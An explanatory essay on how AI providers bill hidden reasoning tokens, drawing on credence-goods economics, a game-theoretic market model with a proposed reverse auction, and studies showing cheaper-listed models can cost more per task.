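# How billing for hidden reasoning tokens shapes provider incentives and reasoning transparency

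## How hidden reasoning is counted and billed

Many AI models write out intermediate work before they answer a question. They restate the problem, try an approach, check it, and sometimes start over. The companies that sell access to these models usually charge the same rate for this work as for the reply, but show customers only a summary of it or nothing. Unlike electricity customers, who have a meter at home, these customers rely on the seller's count of text they can't see, and that count is hard for anyone else to check. This arrangement affects how much reasoning sellers have their models do and how much of it they disclose.

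### From prompt to bill

Providers, the companies that run the models, bill by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* lists Wayne Gretzky's line about the shots you don't take at 11 tokens and the US Declaration of Independence at 1,695. Input tokens are the text a customer sends, and output tokens are the text the model generates. Providers quote a price per million of each, and output costs several times as much as input.

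Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model generates while working on a problem, apart from its answer. Their full text is the reasoning trace. Providers that reveal anything of the trace normally show a reasoning summary, a shorter text derived from it. At Anthropic, a model other than the one the customer chose writes the summary, according to the company's *Thinking*, and no setting returns the trace itself.

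Take a single request. A developer's program sends a prompt to the provider's API, the interface through which one program uses another. The model reasons, and OpenAI puts the usual amount anywhere between a few hundred tokens and tens of thousands. Then the model writes its answer, and the API returns the answer together with a usage record. The sample record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* has these counts:

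| Field | Tokens | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| `input_tokens` | 75 | the prompt |
| `output_tokens` | 1,186 | everything the model generated |
| `reasoning_tokens` | 1,024 | the share of `output_tokens` that went on reasoning |
| `total_tokens` | 1,261 | input plus output |

The output count includes the reasoning tokens, so a customer who added the two figures would count the reasoning twice. Subtracting the reasoning tokens leaves 162 tokens for everything else, so reasoning makes up 86% of this output.

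Even those 162 tokens may not all be visible, because OpenAI also counts some formatting tokens that the customer never receives. A developer reported an example from an older model on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *Discrepancy in Token Counts*. The model answered "Hello, world!", which is 4 tokens by OpenAI's own counting software. The usage record listed 214 output tokens, 192 of them for reasoning, which left 22 for the 4-token answer. The difference costs very little, but it means that customers cannot reconstruct the bill by counting the text they receive, even if they trust the reasoning figure.

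The cost of a request is then a sum of products:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price

Suppose the model uses 3,000 tokens for reasoning and 300 for its answer. In *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a member of the same forum estimates that this would be billed as about 3,300 output tokens, perhaps slightly more because of formatting. At $30 per million tokens, the rate for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's *Pricing*, 3,300 tokens cost $0.099. The hidden reasoning accounts for $0.09 of that, or about 91%.

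The flagship now costs more than that. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens, which makes the same request cost $0.132, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $10, which makes it $0.033. A faster tier triples those rates. The 91% share stays the same in each case because reasoning and answer tokens have the same price. The forum example's prompt also includes 500 tokens of new input and 2,000 that the provider had stored from earlier use and sells at a discount. Together, they add less than half a cent at Astra's rates.

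A customer can cap the spending on a request by setting a maximum number of output tokens. The cap covers both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning comes first. If the model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, the API marks the response as incomplete, and the customer pays for the prompt and the reasoning but gets no answer. OpenAI warns of this and advises new users to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens. At Astra's rate, 25,000 tokens of reasoning would cost a dollar.

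Anthropic's cap works the same way. The company's *Steering thinking* recommends raising the cap or lowering the effort setting (a control that tells the model how much to reason), depending on whether the responses that were cut off needed the reasoning. This advice is sensible, but a customer who has not seen the reasoning will find it hard to judge whether it was needed.

A post on Google's developer forum, *thinkingLevel* (2026), describes a much larger loss of this kind. In June 2026, a customer sent Gemini 3.5 Flash a 42-token prompt asking for a single web address, at a low reasoning setting. The API reported 63,853 reasoning tokens and returned no answer. Across the customer's 391 calls over two days, reasoning made up 77% of all logged tokens, and 40 of the calls accounted for 90% of the reasoning. Most of the other calls used between 700 and 2,000 reasoning tokens, though the customer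 said their prompts were no simpler. A second customer described similar jumps with another Gemini model in two of nine calls at the low setting, but in none of nine when the same tasks ran at medium.

Two customers' logs are too few to show how common such jumps are. But the numbers came from Google's own API. Neither customer could tell whether the model had really written 60,000 tokens about a web address or the counter had gone wrong, and the charge would look the same in both cases.

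### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google bill reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic bill reasoning tokens as output tokens, and Google labels its output price as including them. The three companies differ slightly in how they report the count.

| Provider | Where the reasoning count appears | What the customer can read |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | inside the output total, as `reasoning_tokens` | a summary, if the customer asks for one |
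| Anthropic | inside the output total, as `thinking_tokens` | a summary; on newer models only if the customer asks |
| Google | beside the answer's count, as `thoughtsTokenCount` | a summary, if the customer asks for one |

The middle column matters to developers who switch providers. Google's customers add reasoning tokens to the other output tokens to get the billed output, while the other providers report a total that already includes both. Anthropic gives a sample record with 348 output tokens, 312 of them for reasoning, and calls the 348 figure authoritative for billing.

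The amount of reasoning a customer can see does not affect the bill. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning whether it returns a summary or an empty field, and it does not charge for writing the summary. Google also charges for the full reasoning, although it sends customers only a summary. Customers cannot always avoid the charge by turning reasoning off. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set reasoning to none, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 reject requests to disable it.

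A customer who has paid the output price for hidden reasoning can also pay a second, smaller charge at the input price when the same text is reused on later turns. In a long conversation the model may need its earlier reasoning again, so the API can return an encrypted copy, which the customer cannot read but stores and sends back with the next message. On Anthropic's recent models, old reasoning stays in the conversation by default and counts as input each time. Google's encrypted copies also add to the input count.

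Google has also extended the cases in which a customer pays without getting an answer. Since November 13, 2026, Google Cloud has charged for retrievable tokens in Gemini 4 responses longer than 32,000 tokens, even if the request fails because the customer's machine or Google's server timed out. This puts the risk on the customer, even when the fault is Google's, though there is a fair argument for the charge, since the computation happened and somebody has to pay for it.

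All of this depends on the provider reporting the number of reasoning tokens. *Batch Prediction*, a customer's fault report, describes a large batch job with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in which the usage records lacked the field for reasoning tokens. The model had evidently reasoned, because every response carried an encrypted reasoning signature. The customer's program was supposed to stop after spending a fixed budget, but without that field it could not track the cost of the reasoning.

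### Goods whose buyer cannot judge the quantity

Economists have two terms for this kind of situation: moral hazard and credence good. Moral hazard arises when one party takes an action that another cannot observe, and the other bears some of the cost. A provider fits this description when it decides how long its model reasons and charges the customer for reasoning the customer cannot see. Credence good is a narrower term. It covers goods and services whose seller knows better than the buyer how much the buyer needs, and whose buyer may be unable to tell even afterwards how much was necessary or how much the seller did. Car repairs are the standard example, because even when the car runs again, the owner may still not know whether it needed a new part or whether the mechanic installed one.

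Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer surveyed the theory in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) and brought much of it into a single model. In the model, a customer has a problem that is either minor or major, and only the expert can tell which. An expensive treatment cures both kinds of problem, while a cheap one cures only the minor kind. The expert can cheat by selling the expensive treatment for a minor problem, selling the cheap one for a major problem, or performing the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one.

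Whether the expert does any of this depends largely on two conditions, verifiability and liability. Verifiability means the customer can check which treatment the expert performed, so the expert can't charge for one and perform the other. Liability means the expert has to cure the problem, so they can't do too little. Verifiability also allows prices to remove the incentive for bad advice, because an expert who earns the same margin on both treatments gains nothing by recommending the wrong one.

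Hidden reasoning does poorly on each of these criteria. The customer cannot verify the amount of reasoning. The provider has little liability for the result and may charge even when there is none. If the provider charges *p* for a token that costs *c* to generate, it earns (*p* − *c*) × *g* on a response with *g* reasoning tokens. As long as *p* is above *c*, these earnings grow with every token, whereas equal margins would require the provider to earn the same from long and short responses.

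An experiment with taxis gives some idea of how sellers behave under such conditions. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck, Kerschbamer and colleagues had undercover passengers take 348 taxi rides in Athens. The passengers posed as locals, Greeks who did not know the city, or English-speaking foreigners. The researchers also varied how wealthy the passengers appeared and compared the routes and fares of rides between the same places.

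How drivers cheated passengers depended on what the passengers seemed not to know. Drivers took longer detours with people who seemed unfamiliar with the city. They applied the wrong tariff or invented a surcharge mainly with foreigners, who could be expected not to know the local tariffs. A Greek from out of town was therefore a better target for a detour than for a false surcharge. Apparent wealth also seemed to make fraud more likely.

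Like the foreign passengers in the Athens taxi experiment, customers who buy hidden reasoning cannot check how much they needed or whether they were charged correctly for it. But AI companies differ from the drivers in two ways. A driver will probably never see the tourist again, while a provider serves the same business customers every day, and they can compare total bills and leave. Drivers also take detours on purpose. The length of a model's reasoning depends on its training and default settings, so a provider may overshoot without anyone having decided to. The experiment is good evidence that sellers exploit specific gaps in what buyers know, but it does not show how often AI providers do so.

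### Overcharging, overprovision and underprovision

The three kinds of cheating in the credence-goods model also apply to reasoning tokens if we distinguish three quantities for each request: the number of reasoning tokens billed (*b*), the number the model generated (*g*), and the number beyond which more reasoning would cost the customer more than it is worth (*n*).

- **Overcharging** is billing for tokens that the model did not generate: *b* is greater than *g*.
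- **Overprovision** is generating, and billing for, more reasoning than the task is worth to the customer: *g* is greater than *n*.
- **Underprovision** is spending less reasoning than the task needs, or less than the customer paid for: in the simplest case, *g* is less than *n*.

The customer sees *b* and the provider knows *g*, but nobody knows *n* exactly, although the provider has far more data from which to estimate it. An accusation of overcharging can therefore be settled from the provider's logs, while an accusation of overprovision may have no answer that both sides would accept. The Gemini customer's 63,853 tokens would be a case of overcharging if the counter was wrong and of overprovision if it was right.

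The faults can also occur together. If a task needs 2,000 reasoning tokens and the provider generates 1,000, leaves the task unfinished, and bills for 3,000, it has both overcharged and underprovided. Deliberate overcharging is the more serious fault because it misstates a quantity, which is fraud in most places, while too much or too little reasoning can come from a badly tuned model.

Who has reason to fear which fault depends on how the customer pays.

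**A developer who pays per token** gives the provider *p* × *b* in revenue for reasoning that costs *c* × *g* to generate. An invented token adds *p* to the provider's profit, and a token that is generated but useless adds *p* − *c*. The developer is therefore exposed to overcharging and overprovision. Underprovision is less of a worry because shorter reasoning means a smaller bill, though a provider short of computing capacity might still cut reasoning to serve more customers.

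**A subscriber on a flat-rate plan** pays the same monthly fee however long the model reasons, usually up to a usage limit. Each token costs the provider *c* and brings in no revenue, so the incentive reverses and underprovision becomes the subscriber's main risk. Underprovision is also hard to notice, because the answer is fluent either way and no bill would show a drop in reasoning. The provider can still overcharge if it deducts tokens from an allowance, because an inflated count uses up the allowance sooner.

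The difference between how chat customers and developers are billed has narrowed. In its ChatGPT rate card, OpenAI has replaced per-message charges with token-based charges, and notes that more reasoning effort doesn't change the price per token but can raise the total. Someone who pays for chat this way faces the same billing risks as a developer, but is probably less used to reading usage records.

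**A customer of a third-party host** buys access to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download, from a company that didn't build it. This customer also usually pays per token, so the host gains from a high count just as OpenAI or Anthropic would. But the host has no trade secret in the model to protect, so it can return the full reasoning trace. The customer can then count the tokens with the model's published tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, which makes overcharging much harder to conceal. Overprovision, or generating more reasoning than a task needs, remains possible, though the model's builder largely fixed the length of the reasoning in training and may earn nothing from the host's sales. Underprovision takes a different form here. A host that competes on price can save money by running a compressed version of the model, or by cutting the reasoning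 short, while advertising the original. The customer can test for this by running the same prompts on another host or on its own machine.

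## A market model of how long providers let models think

A provider that earns a margin on every reasoning token profits from generating more of them than the customer needs. But customers who get too little for their money can move to a competitor, which should limit how many extra tokens the provider generates. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model to find that limit.

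Test-time compute is computation spent on answering a query rather than on training the model. One way to use it is to generate reasoning tokens. Another is to have the model answer the same question many times and keep one of the answers, in which case customers also pay for the discarded ones.

### The rules of the game

In this market, each provider runs one AI model, and all providers compete for one kind of task, such as school mathematics problems. A provider picks a compute level, θ, from a fixed list. At that level, its answers have average quality *q*(θ), expressed in dollars. It charges an average price *p*(θ) and pays an average cost *c*(θ) to generate each answer. More compute never lowers quality and always raises the price. It also raises the profit per query, *p*(θ) − *c*(θ), as long as tokens sell above cost.

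Users care about quality minus price:

*V*(θ) = *q*(θ) − *p*(θ)

In the strict version of the model, every user chooses the provider with the highest *V*. In a looser version, users make mistakes, so providers with a lower *V* keep some customers. A parameter β sets how reliably users choose the best provider. A provider's payoff is its market share times its profit per query.

All bills in this model are correct, so it covers overprovision but not overcharging. In the strict version, users also know the average quality and price at every provider. This assumption favors the market, since any waste in that version arises even though users know what they are buying.

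### Two providers, two modes

The paper's opening example has two providers, each with a low and a high compute mode. A user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, and both providers charge 25% more than their costs.

| | Accuracy | Cost | Price | Value to the user | Profit if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 |
| Provider 1, high | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |
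| Provider 2, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.375 | $0.125 |
| Provider 2, high | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 |

In its low mode, provider 1 delivers accuracy worth 70 × $0.02 = $1.40 for $0.3125, which leaves the user $1.0875 better off. In its high mode, the accuracy is worth $1.80 and the price is $1.25, so the user gains only $0.55. The user would prefer the low mode, but would gain only $0.375 from provider 2's best offer and so stays with provider 1 in either case. Provider 1 therefore picks the high mode, which earns it four times as much.

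Social welfare here means the user's value plus the provider's profit. The price cancels out because the provider receives what the user pays, so welfare equals quality minus generation cost. Welfare is $1.15 in the low mode and $0.80 in the high mode, because the extra 20 points of accuracy are worth $0.40 to the user but cost $0.75 to produce. The provider gains $0.1875 from the switch to the high mode, and the user loses $0.5375.

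### How far the leader can go

A market is in equilibrium when no provider can gain by changing its own compute level while the others keep theirs. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists, and that providers who keep making profitable changes one at a time will reach one. Call the provider that could offer the highest value the leader, and let *V*₂* be the best value that any rival could offer. If users always choose the best offer, the leader serves everyone at the level

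θ₁† = max { θ₁ : *V*₁(θ₁) > *V*₂* }

The leader raises compute as far as it can while still beating its best rival. Some rival also has to keep a good offer open even though it wins no customers, because otherwise the leader might be able to raise compute further.

The formula shows that a leader with a close rival has little room to pad its answers. Users always end up with more than *V*₂*, so overprovision can cost them at most the leader's advantage over its best rival, which is $0.7125 in the example. If provider 2 had made an offer worth $0.60, provider 1 would have lost the customer by using high mode, so it would have gone back to low.

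The result also depends on a fixed price per token. Suppose provider 1 could run the low mode and charge $1.02 for it. The user would gain $0.38, still slightly more than from provider 2, and provider 1 would earn $0.77, about three times its profit in the high mode. A seller that could set a price for each task would do this and waste no computation. In the market model, the token price is fixed, so a provider can charge more only by giving a longer answer. Real providers price in much the same way, with one rate per language model whatever the task.

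The paper measures the waste with the price of anarchy, a standard quantity in game theory. It is the highest welfare the market could reach divided by the welfare it reaches in equilibrium, so a value of 1 means nothing is lost. In the example it is $1.15 / $0.80 = 1.4375, which means welfare could be almost 44% higher than it is in equilibrium.

### Twelve small models, four benchmarks

To get realistic numbers, Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated markets in which each provider serves a different open-weight model. Nine were Llama and Qwen instruct models, which follow instructions but have no separate reasoning phase. The other three were reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning their developers trained them on that larger model's outputs. All twelve are small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

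The questions came from four benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (difficult science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The instruct models used compute by writing up to 64 answers to each question. In one variant, called best-of-n, a separate scoring model picked the answer to deliver. In another, the most frequent answer was chosen. The researchers could not directly set how long the reasoning models reasoned, so they generated 32 answers to each question, sorted them by length into five groups, and treated the groups as five levels of effort.

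The simulation used token prices from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models and lists companies that run them. It assumed a 25% markup and put a dollar value on accuracy. The simulated providers then adjusted their compute levels one at a time until none could gain by changing again.

The paper's statement that the market is up to 19% inefficient comes from its best-of-n results on GSM8K, where the price of anarchy was 1.19. This means equilibrium welfare was 16% below the best possible. For the reasoning models on the same benchmark, the inefficiency was about 0.6%. The 19% figure therefore describes models that write many complete answers and discard most of them, not models that reason at length before giving one answer.

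However, the 0.6% is weak evidence that reasoning models waste little, because the data largely exclude long reasoning, where overprovision would cost the most. The researchers discarded every output that was longer than 2,048 tokens or contained almost no reasoning, which left 58.5% of the outputs on GSM8K, 11.1% on GPQA and 3.1% on AIME.

### A reverse second-price auction

The paper also proposes a different market. A user gives a platform some sample questions, and each provider bids a quality and a price. The platform awards the task to the bid with the highest quality minus price. The user then pays the winner

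*P* = *q*₁ − *V*₂

where *q*₁ is the winner's quality and *V*₂ is the value of the second-best bid. It is a reverse auction because the sellers bid for the buyer.

The price a provider bids affects whether it wins but not what it receives, so the provider has no reason to bid above its cost. Extra compute raises the payment only by the quality it adds, while the provider bears the full cost. The provider therefore does best by choosing the compute level that maximizes quality minus cost. This level also maximizes welfare, so the price of anarchy falls to 1.

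In the two-provider example, the auction removes the waste but leaves the user with slightly less than the ordinary market does. Provider 1 bids its low mode at cost, an offer worth $1.40 − $0.25 = $1.15. Provider 2 does the same, and its offer is worth $1.00 − $0.50 = $0.50. Provider 1 wins and receives $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90. Compared with the ordinary market, welfare rises from $0.80 to $1.15, but the user's gain falls from $0.55 to $0.50 while the provider's profit rises from $0.25 to $0.65.

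The simulations on GSM8K show the same variety. These amounts are per 1,000 questions:

| | Instruct models, market | Instruct models, auction | Reasoning models, market | Reasoning models, auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to users | $5.50 | $7.10 | $7.10 | $7.30 |
| Price | $1.20 | $0.32 | $0.18 | $0.30 |
| Provider profit | $0.25 | $0.18 | $0.04 | $0.12 |
| Social welfare | $5.80 | $7.30 | $7.10 | $7.40 |

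With the instruct models, the auction cut the number of answers per question from 16 to 2, and users gained 29% while providers lost 28%. With the reasoning models, users gained 2.8% and the provider's profit tripled. The reasoning models' effort level was the same with and without the auction, so most of their welfare gain must have come from sending every question to the best-value model rather than from shorter reasoning.

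On AIME, the auction made users of reasoning models worse off. The price per 1,000 questions rose from $0.33 to $4.16 and the value to users fell from $48.86 to $45.84, because the winner had a clear lead over the second bidder and the payment rule hands that lead to the winner. (These are the figures that rest on 3.1% of the outputs.)

A real auction would need a platform that can measure quality. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that if the platform grades a sample of the winner's answers and pays for the measured quality, providers gain nothing by exaggerating in their bids. Providers would also have no motive to inflate token counts, because the payment does not depend on them. However, the paper warns that bidders could collude, and the evidence for the auction so far comes from simulation.

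### What users would have to know

The 19% depends heavily on how well users choose. Here are the results for best-of-n on GSM8K at three values of β, again per 1,000 questions:

| Reliability of users' choices (β) | Answers generated per question | Value to users | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32 | $4.40 | $4.70 |
| 1,000 | 16 | $5.50 | $5.80 |
| 100,000 | 4 | $7.10 | $7.20 |

The auction reaches $7.30, so the ordinary market nearly matches it when users are very reliable. Competition limits overprovision well if customers can tell which offer is best.

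The main experiments use β = 1,000, a value derived from laboratory studies of people playing simple games. Buying hidden reasoning is probably harder than playing those games, because a customer has to know each provider's average quality and average total price for its own kind of task, and a provider may change how long its model reasons at any time. A large company that tests several models on its own work may come close to the bottom row of the table, while a small developer who sees the monthly bill go up without knowing why is more likely near the top.

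The number of competitors has grown. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculates that a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly equivalent to going from two equal-sized firms to five. Du also finds that competition drove the fall in token prices more than technology did from May 2024 onward. But a lower price per token restrains the length of reasoning only if customers compare what a finished task costs. In the model, a rival disciplines the leader by offering better value on the whole task, which customers can't see from a list of token prices.

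### What a correct answer is worth

Extra computation is wasteful only if it costs more than the improvement is worth, so the assumed value of accuracy matters a great deal. Artola Velasco and colleagues used $0.008 for GSM8K, $0.02 for GPQA and $0.05 for AIME. They describe these as values per percentage point, but their results fit only if each is the value of a fully correct answer. In the GSM8K auction with instruct models, the price and the value to users add up to about $0.0074 per question, which is $0.008 times an accuracy of 93%. At $0.008 per percentage point, that accuracy would be worth about $0.74.

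The 19% therefore applies to customers for whom a correct answer is worth less than a cent. Doubling that value reduced the auction's welfare advantage over the market from 25% to about 11%, while halving it raised the advantage to about 61%. A programmer might pay several dollars for a working fix, and at the experiments' prices of at most $0.20 per million tokens, even the longest computation would cost little by comparison. But GPT-6.2 Astra costs at least 200 times as much per token, so both the value of an answer and the price of computing it are higher for the customers whose bills matter most.

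Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, reach a different conclusion about token billing because they compare it with a fixed price per request. They had models write either one or eight candidate programs for each of 106 programming tasks and deliver the first that passed a set of screening tests. They calculated which option suppliers would choose under each kind of billing, with the average charge held equal. For two versions of the Qwen3.8 model, suppliers would generate eight candidates under token billing. Under the fixed price they would generate one, except in one case where the two options tied.

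Whether eight candidates are too many depends on the customer. In one run with the non-reasoning version, eight candidates produced 19 more correct programs and 8 more incorrect ones than one candidate did. If mistakes and waiting do the customer no harm, eight candidates are worthwhile once a correct program is worth more than about $0.10. Each dollar of damage from a wrong program raises that threshold by $0.42, and each dollar the customer would pay to avoid an hour's wait raises it by $2.97. Above the threshold, the fixed price causes underprovision and token billing gives higher welfare. Below it, token billing causes overprovision.

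### Whether longer answers raise profits

If every provider earns the same percentage on every token, changing the assumed 25% markup doesn't change which compute level is most profitable, because it scales the profit at all levels equally. The GSM8K results for the instruct models confirm this, since providers chose the same levels at markups of 5%, 15% and 25%. The model depends more on the assumption that each additional token brings in more than it costs.

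Measurements suggest that it often does, and by more than 25%. When Feng and Stiller ran one task at a time, going from one candidate to eight multiplied the bill by 7.7 to 8.7 but the cost by only 1.3 to 2.0, because the hardware generated the eight candidates in parallel. They also found that bills grew faster than costs when they ran tasks in batches.

Company accounts give a rougher picture. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, cites the stock-market filing to report that Anthropic earned about $0.40 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in early 2025, and $2.08 in the quarter that ended in June 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, or about $1.82 per dollar spent on compute and infrastructure. That spending includes training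 new models, so the margin on answering queries was presumably higher. These figures are averages over all of Anthropic's customers, but the incentive depends on the cost of the next token.

The cost of generating an extra token may be very low. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reported that Anthropic had committed to $518 billion of computing that it largely could not cancel. A company that must pay for its chips whether or not it uses them spends little more than the price of electricity to generate another token on an idle chip, so nearly all of the revenue from that token is profit. The incentive to overprovide is then stronger than in the model, though this reasoning applies only to idle chips.

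### When every chip is busy

Suppose a provider has more paying work than its chips can handle. A longer answer then takes up time that the chips would have spent on another customer, and the provider loses the profit on that customer's work. If *d* is the profit lost for each extra token, then

gain from one more reasoning token = *p* − *c* − *d*

If the displaced work sells at the same token price and needs the same chip time per token, *d* equals *p* − *c* and the gain is zero.

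In the two-provider example, the high mode costs four times as much as the low mode. If cost reflects chip time, provider 1 can answer four low-mode queries in the time it takes to answer one high-mode query. Four low-mode queries earn 4 × $0.0625 = $0.25, the same as one high-mode query, so provider 1 no longer has a reason to choose the high mode.

Shorter reasoning can even earn a provider more. Suppose a group of chips generates 3.3 million tokens an hour, which sell for $40 per million. If each request needs 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer, the chips serve 1,000 requests an hour and earn $132 from output. If the reasoning doubles to 6,000 tokens, they still earn $132 from output but serve only about 524 requests. Customers also pay for their prompts. At $0.004 per prompt, that income falls from $4.00 to about $2.10 an hour. The other 476 or so requests have to wait or go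 to a competitor.

Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, include a similar cost in a formal model. Their provider handles one request at a time and turns away any that arrive in the meantime. Its margin on a reasoning token is the price minus the costs of generating the token and keeping the machine occupied. If that margin is positive, the provider sets the longest default reasoning that users will accept. If it is sufficiently negative, the provider sets the shortest. For margins between these two cases, it chooses an intermediate length, because accurate answers also help its reputation.

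Other recent work treats scarcity as a normal condition of this business. In *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026), the capacity to run models is scarce and perishable, and demand for a new model can jump within hours of its release. Moving chips from one model to another takes time and interrupts service. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) adds that faster service ties up hardware that a provider could otherwise share among customers, so the provider has to weigh price, quality and congestion together. The logic of congestion pricing in *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) implies that the price of a job should cover both its own cost and the delay it imposes on other jobs. Discounts for work that can wait are a rough version of this.

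Public figures on how busy any one provider's chips are seem to be lacking, and usage probably varies by the hour. Unused chip time can't be sold later, so an extra reasoning token is almost pure profit on a quiet night but may earn nothing at the busiest time of day. A provider that adjusts reasoning to its load would therefore have reason to let models think longer at night. Customers could check for this by sending the same prompts at quiet and busy hours and comparing the reasoning token counts in their usage records.

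## When the cheaper model costs more

A request costs roughly the price per token times the number of tokens, but providers advertise only the price per token, and many customers choose a model by that alone.

### Eight models, twelve tasks

In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well list prices predict what customers pay. They sent the same questions to eight models and multiplied the tokens each model used by its input and output prices. The original version, from March 2026, used 11,872 questions from nine benchmarks in subjects such as competition mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A May revision raised the number of tasks to twelve and added agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps and uses outside tools.

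Eight models form 28 pairs, so twelve tasks give 336 comparisons. In 32% of them, the model with the lower list price cost more, by a factor of up to 28. The list price is the combined price of a million input tokens and a million output tokens. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of GPT-5.4, but cost 38% more across all the tasks.

The March version compares Gemini 3 Flash with the older GPT-5.2 and breaks down both bills:

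| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output price per million tokens | $3 | $14 |
| Reasoning tokens | 208.7 million | 34.1 million |
| Cost of reasoning | $626 | $477 |
| Cost of prompts and answers | $17 | $50 |
| Total cost | $643 | $527 |

GPT-5.2 cost 4.7 times as much per output token as Gemini 3 Flash, but Gemini 3 Flash used 6.1 times as many reasoning tokens. On one competition problem about a lottery, both models found the right answer by a similar method and wrote it up at similar length. GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, which made Gemini's answer about 2.5 times as expensive.

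To check that reasoning caused the reversals, Chen and colleagues recalculated the March bills as if reasoning tokens were free. Out of 28 pairs, the average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

The headline figures depend a good deal on which models are in the sample. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only one run with its reasoning switched off, and the 28-fold reversal comes from comparing its $7.84 cost on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro with Gemini 3 Flash's $219.50. Haiku accounts for 25 of the 55 reversals in the March version, and without it the reversal rate there drops from 21.8% to 15.9%. A customer can choose a model that doesn't reason, but it may get more answers wrong, and these comparisons don't adjust for accuracy.

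The largest reversal among the models that did reason was almost ninefold. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $366.70 on 4,326 short factual questions, while Claude Opus 4.6, whose list price is more than twice as high, cost $41.20.

Of the 30 reversals that don't involve Haiku, 16 are between models with similar list prices, such as Gemini 3 Flash at $3.50 and Kimi K2.5 at $3.60. In 28 of the 30, one of Google's two models had the lower list price but the higher bill. GPT-5 Mini and MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest list prices, and their bills were usually low too. The March data show that list price can be a badly misleading guide to the bill, but not that cheap models generally reason for longer.

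Among newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 had a lower price per output token than GPT-5.6 Terra but cost about three times as much per call. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) ran several newer models on 30 competition problems in July 2026. A call cost $0.070 on average with Sonnet and $0.023 with Terra, and both models solved more than 90% of the problems. Sonnet then cost $10 per million output tokens, according to Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. Terra cost $15, judging by the 20% cut to $12 in Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*. Both ran at their default settings, which were medium effort for Terra and high effort for Sonnet according to the companies' documentation, so the defaults may explain part of the gap.

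### Dividing the difference between reasoning and turns

On agent tasks, the bill also depends on the number of turns, meaning calls to the model within a longer job. The program resends the earlier conversation at each turn, so an extra turn adds input as well as new reasoning. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) estimates the effect for jobs that average 4.5 turns. Storing text for reuse costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later reading costs a tenth of the normal price. Text that enters on the first turn therefore costs about 1.6 times the normal price by the end of an average job.

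In the revised price study, one model could take ten times as many turns as another on the same query. Price, reasoning and turns multiply together to determine the cost, so the effect of each depends on the other two. For example, halving the price saves more on a long job than on a short one.

Chen and colleagues handle this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the things that jointly produced it. In this setting, one starts with the first model's cost and switches the factors to the second model's values one at a time, noting how much each switch changes the cost. One then does the same in every possible order and averages the results. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which applies the method to training data, gives the general formula:

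φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*) ]

For model costs, *n* is the number of factors, *S* is a set of factors already switched, and *V*(*S*) is the cost after those switches. The sum covers every set *S* that excludes factor *i*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*.

Here is an invented example that counts only reasoning tokens. Model A charges $10 per million tokens and takes two turns, with 6,000 reasoning tokens in each, so the job costs $0.12. Model B charges $5 and takes four turns, with 18,000 reasoning tokens in each, so the job costs $0.36. With three factors, there are six orders in which to switch from A to B:

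| Order of switches | Effect of price | Effect of reasoning per turn | Effect of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| price, reasoning, turns | −$0.06 | +$0.12 | +$0.18 |
| price, turns, reasoning | −$0.06 | +$0.24 | +$0.06 |
| reasoning, price, turns | −$0.18 | +$0.24 | +$0.18 |
| reasoning, turns, price | −$0.36 | +$0.24 | +$0.36 |
| turns, price, reasoning | −$0.12 | +$0.24 | +$0.12 |
| turns, reasoning, price | −$0.36 | +$0.48 | +$0.12 |
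| **Average** | **−$0.19** | **+$0.26** | **+$0.17** |

B's lower price saves $0.19, but its longer reasoning adds $0.26 and its extra turns add $0.17. Together, these averages account for the full $0.24 difference between the two bills.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to their data and found that reasoning tokens and turns were the main causes of the cost differences. According to Moon's summary, the amount of reasoning explains the reversals on single-turn tasks, while extra turns and the context they carry also contribute on agent tasks.

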